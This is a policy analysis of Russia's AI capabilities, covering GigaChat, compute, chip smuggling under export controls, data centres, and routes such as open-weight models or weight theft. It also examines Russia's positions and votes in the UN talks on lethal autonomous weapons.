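Sber, the state-owned bank also known as Sberbank, makes GigaChat, the best-documented Russian model. *GigaChat Family* (GigaChat team, 2025) reports that the team trained it from scratch, starting from random parameters instead of adapting someone else's model. The first open-weight version has 20 billion parameters, of which about 3.3 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word), and was trained on 9.5 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. That gives about 2×10²³ operations, less than a two-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4.

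Sber has since trained a much larger model, GigaChat 3 Ultra, and published its weights in November 2025. The model has about 700 billion parameters, 36 billion of them active at a time, and its design is close to that of V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If Sber used 10 to 15 trillion tokens, a normal amount for a model of this size, training took 2 to 3×10²⁴ operations. That is about as many as for PaLM, which Google announced in April 2022. By this measure Russia was about three and a half years behind, within the range that the HSE unit gave.

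GigaChat was trained from scratch, but nearly two thirds of the web text for its first open version was in English and only about a quarter was in Russian.

Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, uses both approaches. It trained the small YandexGPT 5 Lite itself, but disclosed in 2025 that it had built the larger YandexGPT 5 Pro starting from the weights of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Alibaba. The GigaChat team, a competitor, complains that the YandexGPT family lacks transparency about its training and design. T-Tech, the technology arm of the Russian bank T-Bank, builds its T-pro and T-lite models by adapting Qwen to Russian with further training, which costs a small fraction of what training a model from scratch would.

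Sber's published scores look good next to those of foreign models. On MERA, a set of tests in Russian, GigaChat 2 Max scored 0.67 in early 2025, compared with 0.682 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.677 for DeepSeek V3 and 0.642 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. GigaChat's open version did worse on technical work, solving at most 38 percent of the problems in a standard Python programming test, while a Qwen 2.5 model solved 85 percent.

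There are reasons to discount the MERA result. Sber staff helped create the tests, and the GigaChat team chose which rivals to include in their table. Part of GigaChat's score comes from a Russian arithmetic test on which it got 96 percent and GPT-4o got 73 percent. The comparison is also nearly two years old, and newer models have overtaken every foreign model in it. Sber presented another GigaChat model in November 2026, but international leaderboards rarely include Russian models, so there is little independent evidence on how it compares with the current leaders.

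Igor Ashmanov, a Russian software entrepreneur who favours state control of the internet, warned Putin in December 2025 that officials were leaking state secrets by using better Western models for their daily work. Officials have every political reason to use GigaChat, so they would probably not take that risk if it did the job as well. *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Kiselev, 2026) describes GigaChat as a niche product for the domestic market, particularly the state.

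Russia's models were perhaps a year behind on ordinary question-answering in 2025, and further behind on programming and other work that takes many steps. The lag in performance is shorter than the lag in compute because better training methods, many published by foreign laboratories, let Sber get more from each operation than Google could in 2022.

### Where the chips come from

Russia makes no advanced AI chips, and American export controls bar it from buying them. Its official plan is to master 28-nanometre production by 2030. A smaller number generally means more transistors on the same area of silicon. Leading manufacturers reached 28 nanometres in 2011 and now make chips at 3 nanometres.

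Russian companies therefore train on old or smuggled hardware. The supercomputers Russia uses for training predate the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026). In December 2025 the Russian manufacturer Delta Computers unveiled what it called the country's most powerful AI platform, which holds up to 20 banned H200s. The company's founder acknowledged that "unfortunately, for now, we are on foreign chips".

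Russian companies have bought more than €100 million of Nvidia products since the invasion, according to an investigation of customs records by the Finnish broadcaster Yle, summarised by the Ukrainian news site NV (2026). They bought them through over 300 firms in countries including the United Arab Emirates, Thailand, Serbia and China. Most of these firms made a single shipment, which makes the trade hard to police, because a supplier may have stopped shipping by the time regulators identify it.

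The sum is small for AI training. At about €30,000 each, it would buy some 3,300 H200s, far fewer than the national target requires. Russian buyers also spent some of it on other Nvidia products, so these records include even fewer top chips. But customs records miss whatever smugglers declare as something else. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) cites figures from Kodik that put deliveries of AI servers through unofficial channels in the thousands before they fell sharply. If those servers held several top-end chips each, the trade was much larger than Yle could trace.

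The supply may shrink further. In November 2026, *Nvidia остановила поставки ИИ-серверов сразу в четыре страны Азии* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reported that Dell and Supermicro had told customers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that their Nvidia orders would not ship. Yle identified Thailand as one of the transit countries.

Moscow's response contradicts its own policy. Putin has demanded that Russian specialists train and fully control national models "at all stages" and that Russia have its own electronic components, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions*. Yet in October 2026 a government working group proposed allowing foreign AI chips in state systems and critical infrastructure because, according to CNews, Russian ones are lacking. The state oil company Rosneft called a requirement to use only Russian developers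 and training data technically unfeasible, Charter97, a Belarusian opposition news site, reported.

### Power, money and people

Chips also need buildings and electricity, and the war has made both less secure. Russia had 181 data centres in February 2026, mainly around Moscow and St Petersburg, where Ukrainian drones increasingly threaten them, according to The Record. In October, drones hit Sber and Yandex sites that hold about 11 percent of the country's data-centre capacity. Full repairs could take six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026), and Yandex permanently lost about 3 percent of the cloud data affected by the strikes.

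Putin responded with a decree in November. Meduza's *Putin orders private data centers in Russia to reserve 10%* (2026) reports that private owners must keep a tenth of their space and capacity available for the state. This gives officials a reserve in an emergency, but it adds no chips and leaves companies with less room for their own work. Later that month Putin told Sber's annual AI conference that electricity, power grids and complex components were becoming bottlenecks. He proposed that the state and private investors build data centres together and connect them directly to existing power stations, Kommersant reported.

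Russian companies have little private capital to draw on. In 2020 the Russian stock market was worth 45 percent of GDP, compared with 80 percent in China and 195 percent in the United States. Research and development spending has barely changed as a share of GDP since 2010. The war takes priority in the state budget, which assigned about 13 trillion roubles (roughly $160 billion) to defence in 2026. Kiselev notes that energy companies now pay for air defence themselves.

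The Russian government wants the annual market for developing and installing AI to grow from 12 billion roubles (about $130 million) to 60 billion ($660 million) by 2030. This leaves out what Sber and Yandex spend on their own models, so it understates Russia's total spending on AI. But Amazon expected capital spending of about $200 billion in 2026, much of it for AI, and the Chinese company ByteDance planned about $23 billion. Even if Russia's total were ten times the market target, it would be well below ByteDance's.

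People who could have built Russia's AI industry have emigrated. The digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists had left, although most of them still worked for Russian companies. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, now runs Nebius, a Dutch company that signed a multi-billion-dollar contract in 2025 to supply Microsoft with AI compute. Kiselev argues that no company based in Russia could have won that contract even without sanctions, because foreign clients would fear that Russian agencies could access their data.

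To keep specialists, the government has offered IT workers cheap mortgages and deferment from military service. It also plans to train 70,000 AI professionals by 2030 and to more than double the number of Russian researchers who present at leading conferences. Russia can train replacement programmers fairly quickly, but only a few hundred people in the world have led very large training runs, and a university cannot teach that experience without the hardware. Alexander Vedyakhin, Sber's first deputy chief executive, is more hopeful in Digital Watch's *Russia aims for AI leadership by 2030*, citing local talent and Russian-made models. Sber's results suggest that its engineers use limited compute well.

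### Could Russia catch up without matching the investment?

**Open-weight models** are Russia's easiest route to advanced AI, and Russian companies already use them. The strongest ones now come mainly from China. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best closed models. A company that downloads one pays nothing to train it. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A single smuggled server with eight H200s has about 1,130 gigabytes of GPU memory, enough to run the model.

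One server can support only a limited number of users at once, so a ministry that wanted thousands of AI agents working all day would need many more servers. Russia also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best models. If they stopped, Russian users would keep the models they had but would fall behind as closed models improved. For now, Russia can almost certainly use these Chinese models, and they provide most of the capability it can realistically expect.

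**Chinese chips** would let Russia train larger models of its own. According to CNews' *Россия ищет замену Nvidia* (2026), Russian companies are comparing Chinese alternatives to Nvidia amid a severe shortage. Bendett told Fox News that Moscow could probably get some of the technology it needs as long as it traded openly with China and India. Sber's chief executive, German Gref, went to China in May 2026 to discuss access to the country's most advanced chips, but a person who knew about the talks told Reuters they were inconclusive.

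China is short of AI chips itself. If Beijing keeps Nvidia's chips out to help its domestic manufacturers, Chinese companies will want most of what those manufacturers produce. Chinese sellers also risk American sanctions if they supply Russia. Shipments of a few thousand chips seem likely and would help Russia run models and train medium-sized ones, but it seems unlikely to get enough for frontier training while China's shortage lasts.

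**Foreign data centres** would give Russian companies access to chips they cannot import. The November decree lets them temporarily use computing power abroad, with approval from a government commission and the FSB security service, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Rusya'da yurt dışındaki veri merkezlerinin kullanımına izin verildi*. The decree is meant to keep existing services running after attacks, but a company could also use the permission to train AI models.

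Kazakhstan is the obvious place for a Russian company to rent advanced chips abroad. Many Russian companies operate there without restrictions, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told Putin in November 2026 that Sber and Yandex were welcome. A month earlier, the Kazakh financial group Freedom Holding had announced an order for up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. At the usual eight chips per server, the full order would provide a little over 5 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic. A Russian company that rented all of it for 100 days at 40 percent use could perform about 2×10²⁵ operations. That is several times the number probably used to train GigaChat 3 Ultra and about equal to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

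Freedom would take a considerable risk by agreeing to this. Its founder, Timur Turlov, gave up his Russian citizenship and cut his business ties to Russia in 2022, and Nvidia or the American government could stop further deliveries. Kazakhstan has joined both an American-led AI initiative, Pax Silica, and a Chinese-led one, WAICO. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains that the country needs technology from both powers. Washington is now signalling that Kazakhstan may have to choose between them, according to RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side*. Small rentals through intermediaries are likely and hard to detect, but a rental large enough to train a frontier model would take up most of a big data centre for months, and the centre's owner would know who the customer was.

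**Theft of model weights** could bring Russia to the frontier in a day. The weights of even a very large model fit on a few ordinary hard drives. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, judged that companies could not yet protect their weights from the most capable states. Russian intelligence has shown it can get into well-defended technology companies. In 2024 Microsoft disclosed that hackers whom the American and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service had read senior executives' email and reached some of its source code.

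Russia is not publicly known to have stolen the weights of a frontier model, though a successful theft might stay secret. Copying terabytes without setting off an alarm is harder than reading email. A stolen model would immediately start to become outdated as its maker trained a successor. Russian engineers would also have to run it on Russia's scarce chips, without the maker's software and support. Even so, a few hundred chips could give military and intelligence staff a better model than any they could download. Theft is much less likely to succeed in any given year than the other routes, but it would bring the largest single gain.

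### What Russia could add to a training limit, or escape

If governments capped training runs at 10²⁶ operations, Russian compliance would prevent almost nothing that would otherwise happen this decade. The largest known Russian run used less than a thirtieth of that amount. A Russian company could approach the cap around 2030 only if the country met its computing target, measured in 64-bit operations, and used nearly all its machines to train one model.

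Russia is also a poor place for anyone else to hide a training run above the cap. A foreign company would have to bring in tens of thousands of chips, find power for them in a country whose president complains of electricity shortages, and accept the risk of drone attacks.

Russia could more easily benefit from work that a training cap does not cover. Sber or an army laboratory could download a foreign model, or use stolen weights, and adapt it for cyberattacks or weapons design with a tiny fraction of the compute the cap allows. Inspectors who counted chips in large data centres would not detect this.

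A fixed compute cap would also become less effective over the years, because Russia could match the same capabilities with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued for five years, a developer could match a model that took 5×10²⁶ operations in 2025 with about 3×10²⁴ in 2030. Russia could manage that even on the lowest reading of its exaflop target. The trend may slow, and past data mostly describe simpler models than today's, but a cap meant to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach would have to tighten as training methods improved.

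## What does Russia argue in the UN talks on autonomous weapons?

Russian diplomats accept that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and that people should control them. They object to new obligations, and their reasons have changed little since the expert group began work.

In March 2024 Russia gave the group a paper listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024) as "Approaches of the Russian Federation". It also made its case in a submission to the UN Secretary-General that year, and in a 2025 submission it applied the same arguments to military AI as a whole. Vorontsov (2025) put them more briefly to the General Assembly's disarmament committee that October, in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, and Russia restated them in a working paper in June 2026.

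### "Existing law already covers these weapons"

Russia holds that international humanitarian law (IHL) already forbids using autonomous weapons indiscriminately, disproportionately or without precautions to protect civilians. It sees no convincing reason for new bans or for adapting the law, and says states can address any concern by applying existing rules in good faith.

States in the talks broadly agree that IHL applies, but many doubt that its general rules are specific enough. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, identified two problems. One concerns weapons that target people. IHL protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, but a drone that recognises human shapes may not detect that a man has dropped his rifle. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic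 combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of violations, so it wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

The other problem is that some targets change status. A tank is a military objective by nature, but a civilian bus is one only while it carries troops, and that use could end while the drone is on its way. The ICRC would therefore allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature. Under that rule, a V2U could still attack howitzers, but not the civilian cars and vans that both armies use to move soldiers.

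It is also unclear who is responsible for a mistake. Russia holds the official who orders the mission responsible, but war crimes generally require intent, so an officer who expected the drone to find tanks may not have committed a crime if it hits a bus instead. The chair of the expert group told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that some states want new rules to close such gaps.

Russia's argument that general law is enough would also have ruled out most of the convention's existing protocols. General IHL applied to mines and blinding lasers before states wrote specific rules on them. Russia joined those protocols anyway, so it evidently does not believe this of every new technology. In the speech in which Vorontsov found no grounds for new limits on AI weapons, he called for work on possible binding agreements on information security, where states have also agreed that existing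 international law applies.

### Secret reviews of new weapons

The existing rule that Russia relies on most is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It obliges a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. A reviewer would normally ask:

1. Does a treaty that binds the state ban this type of weapon?
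2. Does the weapon cause unnecessary suffering?
3. Can its users aim it at a specific military objective and limit its effects?
4. Does the law forbid some uses of it, so that the army must restrict them?

The third question is hardest to answer for an autonomous drone, because the answer depends on where the drone flies. Software that works in open fields may fail in a town. In the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), Mexico's delegate argued that tests must reflect the unpredictability of real combat. Delegates disagreed about which changes to a weapon should require a new review, since an update can alter what the software recognises.

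Russia correctly points out that Article 36 prescribes no procedure and does not oblige states to publish the results of their reviews. States normally keep reviews secret because they may reveal a weapon's weaknesses. But the government that wants a weapon also decides whether it is lawful, and secrecy prevents outsiders from telling whether a review took place. According to the Lieber Institute, Russia says that it conducts reviews under its national procedures. No review of the V2U or the antenna-free Molniya is public. It is hard to see how a formal review could keep up with drones that volunteers design in garages and engineers reprogram within weeks.

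States could publish how they conduct reviews without publishing the results. The expert group encouraged voluntary exchanges of good practice in 2023, according to UNODA, and Australia and France organised events on this in 2024. Russia does not object to such exchanges if they protect national security and trade secrets. The exchanges could help a conscientious government improve its reviews, but they would not reveal whether a government had skipped them. Russia also made outside checks harder in 2019, when it withdrew its standing acceptance of the fact-finding commission that the same protocol created to investigate serious violations.

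### "Each state should choose its own form of human control"

Russia calls human control an important limit on autonomous weapons but wants each state to decide how to exercise it. It lists eight methods of doing so, including making the weapon more reliable and controlling its production and disposal, as well as the limits on targets, area and time described earlier. Russia rejects the term "meaningful human control" as political and without a basis in law.

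Part of Russia's argument is reasonable. A ship's defences may have only seconds to stop a missile, and an operator who had to approve every shot would be too slow. Turkey also said in September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, that the group's text should not be read as requiring constant direct control.

Russia's list of methods sets no minimum. If a state may pick whichever ones it likes, almost any weapon would meet the standard. A factory inspector who checks circuit boards may make a drone more reliable but has no influence over whom it attacks. The antenna-free Molniya has a short flight time, and its crew can be trained and can choose the area, but they have no way to stop the attack.

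Russia's wording on intervention has become weaker. In its 2024 submission, Russia stated that the control system "should provide for" intervention by an operator or a higher-level control system, and it repeated this in 2025. In the June 2026 paper, timely intervention is only one of several "possible methods". Russia may not have meant to change its position, because the paper refers readers to the 2025 submission for its principles. But the new wording no longer conflicts with the use of drones that nobody can recall.

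The June paper is also inconsistent about reliability. In one passage, Russia says it is inappropriate to discuss "reliability, explainability and traceability" because it considers these categories subjective and non-legal. Two pages later, it names greater reliability as a way to maintain human control.

### "AI weapons can be more accurate than people"

Russia says it is "common knowledge" that autonomous weapons can outperform human operators and make fewer errors. It argues that they can reduce harm caused by an operator's mistakes or physical and mental state, and can be guided more precisely onto military targets. It used nearly the same words in a paper published by the United Nations (2019). None of these papers includes test results.

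A tired pilot watching a broken video feed will make mistakes that good software might avoid. But accuracy can mean hitting the chosen point or choosing the right target. Terminal guidance helps a weapon hit the chosen point, but it doesn't correct the error if the operator picked the wrong vehicle.

How well software chooses targets depends heavily on how many civilians are nearby. Suppose a drone's software correctly identifies 95 percent of military vehicles but mistakes 5 percent of civilian vehicles for military ones:

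| Place | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Civilian share of flagged vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road near the front | 90 | 10 | 85.5 | 0.5 | Under 1% |
| Town street | 5 | 95 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 50% |

These figures are invented, but the effect they illustrate is real. A recogniser that performs very well at the front could pick civilians as targets half the time in a town. Russia could therefore be right about one use of a weapon and badly wrong about another.

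The record in Ukraine offers little support for Russia's claim. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, according to UN figures cited in a Lieber Institute essay. Combined casualties were 120 percent higher than in 2024. The essay concludes that Russia's use of AI-assisted drones has made compliance with the law worse.

The casualty figures do not establish that conclusion. Human pilots fly most short-range drones, and the figures do not separate out attacks in which software chose the target. Both armies used more drones in 2025, so casualties could have risen even if each drone had become more accurate. UN monitors also count victims in Russian-occupied areas, so Ukrainian drones probably caused some of the harm.

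Precision reduces civilian harm only if the person using the weapon is trying to avoid such harm. Better video, steadier flight and a cable that resists jamming make it easier for a drone pilot to hit a civilian as well as a soldier. UN investigators and Human Rights Watch have described many Russian drone attacks on civilians as deliberate, and in those cases the drone worked as its pilot intended.

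The publicly documented harm from autonomous target selection is much smaller. The clearest case is the Zaporizhzhia strike, which killed three civilians, but the crew may have chosen that site. There are too few such cases to compare the error rates of pilots and software. A fair test would present both with the same mix of military and civilian objects, under the same jamming, and count how often each chose wrongly. Neither army has published such a test.

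The deliberate attacks do not show that removing the operator would help, since a commander who wants to terrorise a town could launch autonomous drones into it. Russia's 2024 submission also lists the operator's "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes" among the causes of harm that machines could reduce. Removing those attitudes may reduce the harm done by a pilot who hates the people below him, but it would also remove a check, because moral attitudes lead some soldiers to spare a man who is surrendering or to refuse an unlawful order.

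### "Humanity and public conscience are not enough for a ban"

Russia argues that the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" cannot be the "absolute and sole sufficient condition" for banning a type of weapon. Both phrases come from the Martens Clause, under which these principles still protect people in war when no treaty covers their situation. The clause is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and lawyer at the Hague peace conference of 1899.

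Put that way, the claim is hard to refute, but few supporters of a treaty rely on conscience alone. The ICRC has ethical concerns but also practical ones about surrender, proliferation and police use. The UN Secretary-General makes a more purely moral argument. Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) quotes him as calling it "morally repugnant and politically unacceptable" to give machines the power to take human life. On this view, even a perfectly accurate machine should not choose whom to kill, because it cannot understand what taking a life means, and better test results would not change that.

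States may still bring conscience into lawmaking. They may ban a weapon simply because they find it abhorrent, as long as they consent to the ban. Before armies had used blinding lasers widely, revulsion helped produce the 1995 protocol against them, which Russia joined.

By June 2026 Russia had moved from saying that ethics was insufficient to saying that it should not be part of the discussion. It called bringing ethical considerations and human rights law into talks on military AI "counterproductive", arguing that they would complicate the practical analysis of international humanitarian law (IHL). By contrast, the Holy See's delegate said at the expert group's August meeting that the moral stakes were much broader than compliance with IHL (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

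### "A definition should come first"

In a paper to the expert group, the Russian Federation (2018) complained that the talks were speculative because no autonomous weapons were operating and states had not agreed on how to define them. It has since asked for a definition that covers future systems, makes sense to engineers as well as lawyers, and does not hold back civilian robotics and AI.

The concern about civilian technology is widely shared. The same software that recognises vehicles can run a car park or guide a drone. Banning it would affect both uses, whereas a rule on weapons and how armies use them would affect only the drone. The African Group, which supports negotiations, also asked that the rules not constrain lawful development of technology for defence.

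Russia's definition is much narrower than the one the group used. It covers "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carry out missions without any operator involvement. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024), a chapter from the Russian think tank PIR Center, words the exclusion as "not munitions". The V2U and the Molniya carry built-in warheads and destroy themselves when they attack, so a government could classify them as munitions. It could also say that an operator is involved because a crew plans the mission. Either argument would exclude the V2U and the Molniya from Russia's definition, although they are the weapons that best fit everyone else's definitions.

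The expert group chose a broader approach. Its GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) already described the weapons by their three functions of identifying, selecting and engaging a target. On 4 September 2026 the chair explained how to read the final version:

- What matters is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended it for.
- A system does not count if the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or group of targets.
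- It does count if people have only set a category and the system chooses among the objects that fit.

A Molniya drone would count as an autonomous weapon if it were sent to find any fuel tank in a district, but not if it were sent to destroy a tank that its crew had picked out.

Russia joined the consensus on this text, which AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The text therefore largely met Russia's demand for a working definition, for the purposes of the convention, before Russia refused in November to negotiate. Russia can reply that the text is provisional and leaves room for later understandings. In June it also said that states must agree on a definition of AI itself before they discuss restrictions. Computer scientists have argued for decades over how to define AI, and a rule based on what a weapon does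 would not need such a definition.

### "The expert group is the right forum"

Russia prefers the expert group because it includes the main developers of these weapons, decides by consensus and, in Russia's view, balances humanitarian concerns with legitimate defence interests. The Russian Federation (2024) called the CCW the "only optimal" platform when explaining a vote in the General Assembly, and cited guiding principles that the convention's parties adopted in 2019. Those principles only partly support Russia's position, because they describe the convention as "an appropriate framework" and do not exclude others.

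Many governments that want a treaty also favor this forum. In August 2026 Brazil spoke for 39 parties that wanted to negotiate within the convention. They included Pakistan, Kazakhstan (a Russian ally) and most of the European Union. Britain, which had not joined the call for a treaty, also considered the convention the right place.

The disagreement is mainly about whether the forum may produce law. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, wrote in 2024 that a handful of states clearly had no intention of ever letting the convention negotiate a treaty. In a paper later that year, the Russian Federation (2024) said the convention had shown a real ability to respond to humanitarian threats. But its last new protocol dates from 2003. If each side can block a result, the side that prefers existing law has the advantage.

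The forum is also less inclusive than Russia suggests. About a third of UN members are outside the convention. They may attend but have no part in its decisions. Russia wants non-governmental groups to have a limited role. At the August meeting, its delegate warned that Russia would reopen the rules of procedure if such groups accused states.

### Which claims are Russia's alone?

Several of Russia's arguments come almost directly from the 2019 guiding principles, which every party accepted. Those principles affirm that IHL applies, that human responsibility must remain, that people and machines can interact in various ways, and that rules should not hamper peaceful technology. The main positions differ in what governments want to add:

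| | New treaty? | Human control | Preferred definition | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | No | Each state chooses the form | Fully autonomous systems, excluding munitions | CCW only |
| United States | No | Human judgement, without a single standard | By function, with lethal force | CCW |
| China | Open to one in principle | People must be able to suspend the weapon | Very narrow | CCW |
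| India | Not now | People remain responsible | Accepted the 2026 text | CCW |
| States that want a treaty | Yes | A common requirement with specific measures | By function | CCW, though some would go elsewhere |

The United States takes the legal position closest to Russia's. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the United States largely favours letting states impose their own controls in line with IHL. But in 2024 the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and Poland, proposed draft articles containing prohibitions and other measures based on existing IHL. According to the United Nations transcript, the American delegate said in September 2026 that the group's draft handled both prohibitions and regulation well, and that the main remaining task was to state the law correctly. Two months later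 Russia reportedly objected to the words "prohibitions and restrictions".

China's position is harder to classify. PIR Center groups it with Russia and India as joint opponents of a binding instrument. But in 2018 China called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, and in a 2022 working paper it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Unacceptable weapons have five traits, including that nobody can stop them once they start and that they kill indiscriminately. Few armies would admit to wanting such weapons, so the ban would restrict China little. China also says people must be able to suspend acceptable weapons at any time, which is stricter than anything in Russia's June paper. In their accounts of the November conference, Løvold and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blame Russia and the United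 States, not China.

India opposes a treaty for now and has worried that one could stigmatise technology that developing countries need. Russia also cites developing countries' access to AI, but unlike India, it objects to almost every term that other governments propose.

More than 70 states supported starting negotiations on a legal instrument, according to the ICRC. They differ on how strict it should be. Sri Lanka and the Holy See want an explicit ban on weapons that target people, while France was ready to accept the September text without one. Ukraine called the draft a solid basis but warned that any instrument must reflect the realities of war, because its effectiveness depends on whether states are ready to accept it.

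Many other states agree with Russia that IHL applies, that control need not be direct and that the convention is a good forum. Far fewer agree with it in excluding munitions from the definition of autonomous weapons, treating ethics as a distraction and refusing to discuss whether a system is explainable.

### What rules could Russia accept on its own premises?

Russia's papers contain enough material for a modest set of rules. If it meant what it wrote, it should be able to accept that:

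- an army must limit each autonomous weapon's targets, area and time of operation;
- a trained, identifiable official must order each mission and answer for it;
- developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions;
- a person or a higher-level control system must be able to change or stop the mission;
- states must keep the weapons away from armed groups and criminals.

The fourth rule would matter most. It would exclude the V2U without a modem and the Molniya without an antenna, unless Russia claimed that onboard software was the "upper-level control system". Requiring a person would close that loophole. Examiners could partly check compliance by looking for a receiver in a drone's wreckage, but proving who had chosen its target would be much harder.

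For the same reason, Russia is unlikely to accept this rule while the war lasts. A receiver is of little use under heavy jamming, and Ukraine is testing similar drones. A time limit might be easier for both armies, because a drone can switch off its warhead without a radio signal. The convention's amended protocol on mines, which Russia has joined, offers a precedent. It requires that at most one in a thousand remotely delivered anti-personnel mines still work after 120 days. For a drone, the limit would be minutes, and it would protect people only from late attacks, not from a wrong choice of target early in the flight.

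Russia could not accept a single standard of meaningful human control or compulsory publication of weapon reviews without abandoning its position. A ban on targeting people conflicts with that position less clearly, because Russia already counts limits on types of target as a form of control, but it wants each state to set those limits itself.

The legal form of an agreement may be a bigger obstacle than its content. In its June paper, Russia envisages recommendations and guiding principles, which would not bind anyone. In November 2026 other states offered drafts that would mainly "specify" and "codify" existing IHL, according to Løvold, and Russia still did not agree to negotiate. If the existing rules are as clear and sufficient as Russia says, it should lose little by writing them down, unless it fears that others would judge its drones by them.

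## How has Russia used its veto and its votes?

Russia has never been the only country to oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons, but it stands out more for its willingness to delay meetings on the subject by withholding consent to their agendas and rules. In the UN General Assembly, where it has no veto, it has voted against every resolution on autonomous weapons, and each has passed by a wide margin.

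### The talks up to 2023

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the convention's parties first discussed autonomous weapons at informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and then created the expert group. Opposition to a treaty was broad in those years. In 2017 France and Germany proposed a non-binding political declaration. When Austria, Brazil and Chile asked for a negotiating mandate in 2018, Russia, the United States, Israel, South Korea and Australia opposed it. Unlike the others, Russia also held out for seven days of meetings in 2019, when most states wanted ten.

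In November 2019 Russia joined the consensus on the eleven Guiding Principles. The principles created no new duties, so Russia gave up nothing by accepting them.

At the review conference of December 2021, most of the states that spoke wanted to start negotiating a treaty. The United States, Russia and India were among those that did not, and Washington proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead. The parties settled on a mandate for the expert group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (quoted in United Nations, 2022). The American position would have been enough to prevent a treaty mandate even without Russia's.

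The expert group met in March 2022, eleven days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Russian delegation refused to adopt the agenda, saying that travel restrictions kept its experts from reaching Geneva. European states had closed their airspace to Russian aircraft, but diplomats from Russia's permanent mission in Geneva were present and raised the objection. The chair turned the session into informal talks, so delegations could exchange views but not take decisions.

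In November 2023 Russia accepted the mandate to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". That phrase let supporters of a treaty work on possible treaty language while opponents could still refuse one at the end.

### Votes without a veto

The General Assembly handles these subjects in its First Committee, on disarmament, where every UN member has one vote. Its resolutions don't bind anyone. They do force governments to take a public position, which consensus talks allow them to avoid. The committee's votes on the yearly resolution on autonomous weapons, and on the first resolution on military AI as a whole, went as follows:

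| Year and subject | Main request | For | Against | Abstained | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, autonomous weapons | A UN report on states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 | Russia, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger |
| 2024, autonomous weapons | Consultations in New York open to all states | 161 | 3 | 13 | Russia, Belarus, North Korea |
| 2024, military AI | A UN report on states' views | 165 | 2 | 6 | Russia, North Korea |
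| 2025, autonomous weapons | Completing the expert group's text with a view to negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 | Russia, Belarus, Israel, North Korea, United States |
| 2026, autonomous weapons | Moving to negotiations in the CCW | 163 | 5 | 9 | Russia, Belarus, Israel, North Korea, United States |

In 2026, about 92 percent of the states that voted supported negotiations (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

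Russia has consistently voted against the resolutions, but the countries voting with it have changed. In 2023 and 2024 the United States voted for them, and India was the only major Western or Asian military power to join Russia, in 2023 only. By 2025 the United States was voting against them too. This change could be due to the new American administration or to the resolution becoming more demanding, since earlier ones asked only for reports and consultations. China abstained in 2023 and was not among the five opponents in 2026.

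Russia mostly explained its votes by its preference for the CCW, and it did not want the Assembly to start a rival process. That was a coherent reason to oppose the New York consultations of 2024, although the two bodies did work together. The Dutch government's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* records that the chair of the CCW's expert group briefed the consultations on his progress.

The same reason cannot explain the 2026 vote, because the resolution's supporters were asking the CCW itself, Russia's preferred forum, to negotiate under the rule that gives Russia a veto. A year earlier, Vorontsov had told the committee of Russia's "unwavering commitment" to the convention. Moscow evidently values the convention as a place to discuss autonomous weapons but does not want it to produce a treaty on them.

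### How the September report became weaker

The GGE on LAWS warned in the December 2025 version of its draft that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". This is a normal rule of bargaining, but when every delegation has a veto, it favours whichever one wants least from the talks. A delegation can accept a paragraph in March and still withdraw its agreement in September to win concessions elsewhere.

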